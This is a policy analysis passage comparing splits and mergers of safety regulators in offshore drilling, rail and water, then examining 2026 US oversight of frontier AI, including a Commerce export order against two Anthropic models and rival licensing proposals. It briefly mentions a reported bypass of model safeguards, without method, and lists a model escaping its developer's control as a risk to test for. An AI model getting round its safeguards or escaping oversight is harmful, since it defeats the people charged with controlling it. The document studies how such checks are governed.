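This split did create a second approval. A company needed BOEM to approve its exploration plan and BSEE to permit the well.

The Interior Department ordered the split of its offshore agency in May 2010, about eight months before an independent commission issued its report. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* nonetheless credits the split to the commission, which found that combining leasing with safety had created dangerous conflicts of interest. The commission criticized the old agency's dependence on revenue, but it also found that the agency lacked the money, training and engineering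 experience to oversee deepwater drilling, which a split does not provide.

A split also does not stop inspectors from taking gifts, since an inspector who works only on safety can still accept them. In May 2010 the department's inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and other gifts from oil companies. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BSEE's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

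On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior reversed half of the split by merging BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration, but it left revenue collection separate. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, blames the two-bureau structure for duplicate managers and computer systems and for extra work in coordinating decisions. It also argues that "operational failures by companies and operators" were the main causes of the disaster, not the old agency's organization.

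That is only partly right. The presidential commission blamed the companies for the immediate mistakes, but it called the root causes systemic and said government policy had to change as well. The order also says the merger will help the government pursue its "energy dominance" priorities. One director will therefore be responsible for both expanding drilling and judging whether it is safe, the conflict that worried people in 2010.

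Energy lawyer Jim Noe said people had discussed reuniting the offshore energy regulators ever since the split, and he attributed the decision to efficiency rather than pressure from oil companies (Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026)). Two days before the merger order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026)).

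The merger's effects will be hard to separate from those of a shrinking workforce. Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that both bureaus had already lost scores of staff and that the administration wanted to cut the new agency's funding. The department says that it carries out about 12,000 inspections a year and that all its safety rules remain in force.

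### British rail

Before 2006, British railways had a form of two-regulator approval. A company that wanted to run passenger trains needed a licence from the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), the economic regulator. It also needed the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety in most British workplaces, to accept its safety case. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash that killed 31 people, recommended that HSE remain the safety regulator.

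The government overruled him. In July 2004 the transport secretary, Alistair Darling, announced that ORR would take over rail safety. Darling had complained that too many organizations were involved in it, and told Parliament that safety needed "a clear industry focus" and should be part of how the railway ran (Hansard (2004)). Railway Gazette wrote that the rail inspectors had lost expertise under HSE, and that a "rush to prosecute after every accident" had made the railway more expensive to run.

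HSE's governing commission objected that a safety regulator should be independent of its industry. Its chair, Bill Callaghan, wrote to Darling asking him to confirm that the move was not meant to relax the rules, "as some in the industry appear to want". Darling replied that the same inspectors would enforce the same law, and that the move did "not stem from criticism of HSE". Wired-Gov's *The Department for Transport's (DfT) Rail Review* (2004) reproduces both letters.

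The feared decline did not happen after ORR took over in April 2006. From March 2007 until August 2020, no passenger died in a train crash on the main line. RAIL's *Should the regulator's role be redefined?* reports that the merger is widely seen as a success. ORR has also used its double role to examine how rail companies weigh the costs and benefits of safety measures, which neither an economist nor a safety inspector could easily do alone.

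However, HSE said its main safety indicators had been improving since 1990, so the trend began long before the merger. By the end of 2003 the industry had also fitted a system that automatically brakes many trains that pass a red signal. One critic quoted in RAIL doubts that the merger changed how ORR works and says it "never put economics and safety together".

### English water

When the government privatized the water industry in 1989, it set up three main regulators. Ofwat controls prices, the Drinking Water Inspectorate checks tap water, and an environmental regulator, now the Environment Agency in England, controls pollution. In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* recommended a single regulator for England. The new regulator would take over the work of Ofwat and the inspectorate, and the water functions of the Environment Agency and of Natural England, which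 protects wildlife.

The commission found both duplication and gaps. The companies' trade association complained that companies had to send more than 30 reports on sewage overflows in one year, many on slightly different forms. Yet no regulator had complete information on the condition of the pipes and treatment works. The Environment Agency inspected equipment only to see whether it met pollution permits, while Ofwat collected data on failures.

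The Environment Agency also decided what companies had to build before Ofwat examined the cost. Companies could have offered a choice of solutions for 2,700 projects in the latest spending round but did so for only 22% of them. Projects worth more than £15 billion went ahead without a proper comparison of costs and benefits, or with one that made no difference to the decision. A merger would not fix all of this, since the law required many of the projects whether or not they were worth the money.

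The regulators thought they could solve these problems without merging, for instance through a new committee with legal powers to coordinate them. Their existing joint programme for large water supply projects seemed to work well, which was some evidence for this. The Independent Water Commission preferred one board accountable for everything, although it expected a merger to be slow and disruptive. The merger of five communications regulators into Ofcom in 2003 took three years and two Acts of Parliament, and cost at least £80 million.

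The most successful part of the old system was a small, specialized regulator. The Drinking Water Inspectorate has 58 staff, and English tap water is of high quality. The commission wanted to preserve this independence inside the new body, so that the board could not overrule the chief inspector on technical questions of drinking water safety. The inspectorate also recovers its costs from the companies it regulates. Industry funding therefore doesn't always produce a weak regulator, at least when companies have to pay and can't choose a different one. (One proposal for an AI standards body also relies on industry funding.)

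The government accepted the idea of a single regulator on the day the report came out, according to CMS's *A change in course for the water industry*. It confirmed the plan in Defra's white paper *A new vision for water* (January 2026). The merger needs legislation, but the government had not published a bill by 2 December, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. Ministers have meanwhile asked local leaders to set up eight regional water councils, which Hardy's *Regional water councils* (2026) says will identify local priorities and shape planning.

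MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee give the merger only tentative support in *Reforming the water sector* (2026) and warn that companies could capture the new regulator. Its staff are meant to work much more closely with companies than Ofwat's do, so the risk comes from the style of supervision as well as from the merger.

### Did the structure make the difference?

| Change | Did it separate safety from promotion or revenue? | How many bodies had to approve? | What else changed around the same time? |
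|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1975 | Yes | One federal body before and after | Orders for new reactors collapsed |
| US offshore drilling, 2010–11 | Yes | One before, two after | Stricter rules for wells, more inspection capacity |
| British rail, 2006 | No, safety was already separate | Two before, one after | Automatic braking, more investment |
| English water (planned) | No | Several now, one planned | – |

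The nuclear and rail cases are the most informative because in both, much the same staff went on enforcing much the same law for a new employer. One was a split and the other a merger, and neither had an obvious effect on how strict the regulator was. This suggests that staff, expertise and legal powers matter more than whether regulators are split or merged. The offshore and water cases also support this view. The old drilling regulator lacked engineers, and the Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report* notes that shortages of resources had reduced monitoring of rivers and lakes.

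Still, before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence. Governments tend to reorganize regulators after a disaster, when companies are already taking more care and legislators are willing to spend more. Some improvement would probably follow no matter what the government did.

Disasters are also too rare to be a good measure of whether the split worked. The Minerals Management Service lasted 28 years and oversaw one disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. If such disasters happen at random at that rate, almost 60% of 15-year periods would pass without one. The absence of another during the 15 years or so of separate bureaus is therefore very weak evidence that the split worked. Counts of smaller accidents would be more useful, but only if compared with those in a similar industry whose regulator did not change. The study of bank examiners is much stronger evidence because the two kinds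 of examiner took turns at the same banks.

### Promotion and approval are different reasons to split

Governments divide a regulator for two reasons. One is to keep the people who judge safety away from the people who promote the industry or collect money from it. The other is to require two separate approvals. Only the offshore split both separated these roles and required two approvals.

Separating safety from promotion has the better support. Even the governments that merged regulators kept some separation. The Interior Department left revenue collection outside its new agency, and Darling stressed that ORR was independent of both the government and the industry. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. Japan moved its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima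 disaster. These examples show that officials widely agree on separation, but not that it reduces accidents. The NRC's history shows that an independent agency can still be too close to its industry.

A government can also end the conflict without creating a new agency. In 1996 Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties and left the agency otherwise intact. Critics later faulted the FAA for trusting Boeing too much over the 737 MAX, which suggests that this change did not fully solve the problem either.

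The evidence for separate approvals is weaker. Britain's railways went from two approving bodies to one with no visible harm to safety. The argument about promotion also does little to support California's two approvals for robotaxis, since neither the DMV nor the CPUC exists to promote robotaxis or earns royalties from them. The case for two approvals there therefore rests on the argument that the agencies ask different questions.

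The argument about promotion applies more directly to CAISI, because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow. Moving CAISI's testers to an independent agency would remove that conflict without requiring a second approval.

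## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which tests frontier models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology. In June 2026 Commerce used its export powers to cut off access to two Anthropic models three days after their release, although government testers had already examined the safeguards on one of them. This was the first time one part of the US government had tested a frontier model and another had controlled who could use it.

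### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Commerce acted. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about models that could help people break into computer systems. It gives the leading roles to three bodies:

- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies find and fix software flaws.
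- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal systems and helps hospitals, banks and utilities obtain AI tools for defence.

The three also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. The NSA's threshold is classified, so a developer may have to ask before it knows whether the framework applies to its model. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and CAISI does not appear in the order.

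The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An essay on the legal website Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

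But the order also left every agency's existing powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports.

### Eighteen days in June

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small group of security partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires export licences | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
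| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organizations for Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic | The listed organizations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | The public, from 1 July | The listed organizations, with more to follow |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to organizations doing defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

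Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards. The government learned of their report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic did not need a licence to supply American customers, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,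 so it shut off both models for every customer that night.

A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

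Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the safeguard blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In his letter, he relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on Anthropic's release of current and future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

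### What an "is-informed" letter does

The Commerce Department usually controls a type of export by publishing a rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by privately sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment.

Commerce has often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. They often come before a broader public rule. The breadth of the June letter was new, since it covered every foreign person in the world and Commerce normally aims these letters at particular buyers.

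The letter also imposed a licence requirement for the whole world, yet it had fewer checks on it than a licence for a single sale would have had. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application too. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick then restored access by writing further letters instead of granting licences.

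### The two sides' reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not set out the evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation, summarized in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). By Sacks's account, the export order was a last resort after a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated a serious weakness and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model.

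Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some of Anthropic's older models, could find the same flaws. It argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

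Anthropic's best argument is its comparison with other models, because blocking one model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from another. But Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself. The government may also have worried more about what else the method might unlock than about the flaws in the report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can outperform all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A published technical assessment from CAISI might have settled many of these questions.

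Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, Anthropic was fighting that decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government planned no similar controls on comparable models. Within two weeks, however, the administration was also limiting OpenAI's newest model, which makes it less likely that punishment was the only aim.

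Anthropic said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier.

### An export licence used as a commercial permit

In practice, the export licence worked as a commercial permit. It determined who Anthropic could supply its models to, and the 26 June list set out the permitted customers. Unlike a robotaxi company, Anthropic had needed neither this permit nor a safety approval before it released the models.

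The think tank CEPA complained that the government had disabled a model it had "reviewed and cleared" before launch. This overstates the review, because CAISI cannot clear or block a model. Only Anthropic had to decide that Fable 5 was ready, so if the model's safeguards were too weak, no regulator had wrongly approved it. Commerce also did not have to explain what the pre-launch tests had missed.

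If Anthropic was right about the weakness, the order amounted to a false refusal. It took away a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. According to Baran, more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

The tester (CAISI) and the licensing office (BIS) were also not independent of each other, since one cabinet secretary was in charge of both. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that CAISI, elsewhere in Commerce, handled assessment. But when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he credited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach foreign military intelligence (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Both statements can be true if BIS relied on CAISI's tests to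 judge that risk, in which case both bodies based their views on the same government tests.

The FAA also shares a department with its commercial counterpart, but it can refuse an airline its certificate. If CAISI's staff thought the June order was a mistake, they could only tell their superiors, including the official who had signed it.

Commerce imposed what News Times called the government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations, even though the department's role in promoting business might have suggested leniency. One case is weak evidence of how the department would usually behave, especially since some of the pressure came from outside it. The White House was involved, and by Baran's account so were reviewers at the NSA.

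Export law also addresses a narrower risk than a safety regulator would. Commerce could act because foreigners might misuse the models. An American criminal could have used the same weakness, but the letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans. Anthropic shut the models off in the United States only because it couldn't tell which users were American. Developers that want to avoid another total shutdown now have a reason to check their customers' nationality. If they do, the next order of this kind will leave the model on sale in the United States with whatever weakness prompted the order.

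Unlike an ordinary commercial permit, the licence restricted some internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The restriction depended on employees' nationality, not on what they were doing with the model. Rozenshtein warned that a control on employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order's main advantage is speed. Commerce acted three days after the release, and the models were offline the same night. California's CPUC, by contrast, approved Waymo's expansion two months after a recall and did not mention the recall. Some of a model's weaknesses will be found only once outsiders can use it, and a regulator that could refuse a model only before launch could not act on them.

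### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority it claimed, because it was unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and gets a reply, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on remote servers.

Past guidance from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggests that it lacks the power to control remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to cover remote access, a change Congress would hardly need if BIS already had that power.

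The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, such as China and Russia, but its restrictions covered people from every country. It cited one other authority, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown thought the security concern had a factual basis but found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on it.

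The government has two possible replies. One is based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling access might amount to releasing the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules are more lenient towards ordinary software in a similar position. A determined engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover only the source code.

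The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considered this arguable and called the overall legal framework plausible on its face. But this argument would justify controlling only those answers. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which was the point in dispute.

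On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In that case, Commerce would keep the power it used to issue the order without a judge having reviewed it.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step", expected a wider release within weeks, and said that such reviews were not sustainable.

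There is a good safety argument for a staged release. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, letting the operators of power grids and banks use it first gives them time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic had chosen on its own to release Mythos 5 in a similar way.

But OpenAI acted on a request, and it made its announcement two weeks after Commerce had shown what could happen to a company that refused one. Anthropic's customer could take Lutnick's letter to court and argue about the regulations it cited. Because OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, a customer left off the list had no comparable document to challenge.

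The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the supposedly voluntary executive order had turned out to be a mandatory system of prior approval.

### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials went through the text with a larger group of companies on 4 August, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited did not know what the framework said.

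Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before release, under rules that require secure storage, limits on which employees can use the model, and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product. That makes the tests more realistic, but it leaves less time to fix any problems, and by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

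Several officials conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. In mid-August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If a dangerous model passes the review, each participant can say that someone else made the judgement.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. As Campus Technology points out, being downloadable does not make a model harmless and may make it harder to control. A developer can withdraw a closed model in an evening, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall copies of an open one. Review before release therefore matters more for open models, at least once they are as capable as closed ones. The exemption also means a company could avoid review by releasing its model openly, though it would be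 giving away a product it could have sold.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued to obtain the framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that by 15 September the government had handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. A month later the White House had still not published the text. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how many models have been reviewed, or whether the review changed or delayed any of them.

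The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Kessler's testimony supports that reading. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still legally decline the review, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The strength of that threat depends on the disputed claim that using a model is an export. A company willing to lose weeks of sales could make Commerce defend that claim in court.

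## Who would test and who would decide: laws and proposals for frontier AI

In June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for permanent federal oversight of frontier AI, and two members of Congress circulated a draft law. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in July. None of these proposals would require a developer to get approval from two public bodies before selling a model. Most would have one organization test the model and another decide what to do about the results. In some, the developer makes that decision.

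The plans also differ on what triggers a review and who can take a model off the market later. Nearly all leave ordinary consumer harms, such as fraud and loss of privacy, to other laws.

### OpenAI: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require developers of the most capable models to let CAISI evaluate those models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

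A published warning could have some effect even without a veto. Customers and foreign governments would see it, and a developer that ignored it would be in a weak position if it were later sued. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the blueprint provision by provision, points out that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. The institute also sees a legitimate benefit in OpenAI's design, because no single government censor would stand between a company and its users.

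Under OpenAI's proposed rule, if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. British law, by contrast, requires a new bank to wait for approval even if its regulators are late. The institute notes that OpenAI's rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overworked. It suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would still protect developers from an endless wait.

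CAISI's capacity would depend mainly on hiring. The institute estimates that the June draft law implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 100 engineers and nothing else.

The blueprint contains one real barrier to sales. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had undergone a recognized safety evaluation. As OpenAI words this condition, though, a developer could meet it even if its system failed the evaluation.

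Outside auditors would check each year whether large developers had followed the safety rules. Organizations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments, which would cover powerful models in internal use. These reviews would inform the government about models that developers did not plan to sell, but would not give anyone the power to stop their use.

OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks but leave states free to act on other matters, such as protecting children. The institute warns that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop tests for some of the dangers, including a model escaping human control. In the meantime, the federal law would leave neither level of government with working rules.

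### Anthropic: several bodies must act to block a model

Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and another document when they released a materially riskier model.

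An outside evaluator would read the full risk report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish its own view of the danger. The evaluator would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests the government could rate evaluators for rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random.

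A government agency could then intervene on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release more models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offers lawmakers optional limits on the agency. One would bar it from acting on its own assessment of a model's danger, and another would make it go to court for every remedy.

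With both limits, the design becomes something like two-regulator approval in reverse, because several bodies have to agree to block a model. If the developer reports no serious danger, the evaluator must find one, the agency must act on it and a court must agree. Suppose each of the three makes the wrong decision 10% of the time and their errors are independent. An unsafe model would then stay available 27% of the time, compared with 1% if two such bodies had to approve it first. A safe model would almost never be blocked.

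That calculation understates the agency's powers under the full proposal. The agency could also act against a missing or poor evaluation before anyone found a danger, and Anthropic would allow temporary emergency measures before a court ruled. The limits on the agency also address a real problem, since an agency with broad discretion could punish a company for political reasons. But they reduce false refusals by allowing more false approvals, which may be the wrong choice for catastrophic risks.

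In October Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill narrower than the company's framework. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Politico obtained. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models and have 72 hours to report any imminent danger. Commerce could block a model only by going to a federal court, and only if the model created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

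Under that bill, Commerce would probably have struggled to get a court order against Fable 5 in June, because it would have had to show a judge that the weakness in the safeguards could soon cause harm on that scale. The letter it actually used didn't need a judge's approval.

The draft would also override some state laws, including California's main law on frontier AI. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its framework. AI safety advocates criticized the draft, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

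### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by the brokerage industry, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. FINRA's rules have the force of law for its members, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas.

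On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would set the tests and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on dangers to national security. A model would count as frontier if it scored high enough on the body's benchmarks, whatever its country of origin and whether it was open or closed. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

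Hassabis would eventually give one organization the power both to test models and to refuse them. He also wants developers to work with it on serious flaws that appear after release, but he does not propose letting it withdraw a model. At first the organization would consult the companies it was testing when developing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

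The White House was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, how it would test models, or what the SEC would do. By late August officials had circulated a draft executive order, but the effort had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

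The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulator but not how to judge whether a model could help somebody make a virus. Thomas, who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, would instead build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff. They would stay in the Commerce Department but move out of NIST, which is not a regulator. He concedes that Commerce tends to favour industry, but argues that no federal agency would be free of political control because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He thinks independence has to come from the self-regulator's board, which the president could not dismiss.

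The same argument weakens the case for two federal regulators. If one president can dismiss the heads of both, White House pressure could make both approve an unsafe model or refuse a safe one.

Thomas's version is closer to two-regulator approval than Hassabis's. The self-regulator would test models, including those for internal use, and a developer could not use a model until it passed. The government supervisor could later suspend a model or fine its developer, even if the self-regulator had approved the model. The supervisor would not have to approve each model beforehand, so a wrongly approved model could still reach users before the supervisor acted. A developer could appeal a decision against it to the self-regulator's board, then the supervisor and finally a court. Nobody has the same incentive to appeal an approval, so the supervisor would have to look for wrongly approved models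 itself.

A new American brokerage firm normally has to register with the SEC and also join FINRA or a similar body before it opens. These AI plans leave out a comparable requirement to satisfy two bodies before entering the market.

The model has critics on the left and the right. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for such bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that an AI version might write rules, inspect laboratories, judge disputes and impose penalties, and that each of these powers raises a different constitutional problem when given to a private body. Thomas answers the constitutional objection by arguing that the supervisor must approve every rule and be able to enforce the rules itself.

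### Who should pay the testers

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators is the credit rating business before the 2008 crash. Nguyen was formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. Before the crash, the rating agencies competed for this business and gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

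They would divide the work of testing into three parts, with separate money for each:

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards group independent of developers | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Build and maintain shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks | AI companies |
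| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, for instance RAND working with a civil rights group | Long-term funding tied to guaranteed access to models |

Separating the body that sets safety standards from the one that tests models makes it harder to hide a fall in standards. A single industry-funded body that defined safety, built the tests and marked them could quietly lower the pass mark if too many important models failed, and outsiders might not notice. Evaluators who could not change the standard would have to report that a model had failed it.

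The comparison with credit ratings fits a market of competing evaluators better than a single standards body. Bond issuers had power over the rating agencies because they could take their business elsewhere. The companies that pay for England's Drinking Water Inspectorate cannot, and the inspectorate has a good record. Hassabis's standards body would also have no competitor. Anthropic's outside evaluators and OpenAI's auditors would be more exposed to pressure from the companies they assess, unless the government assigned them.

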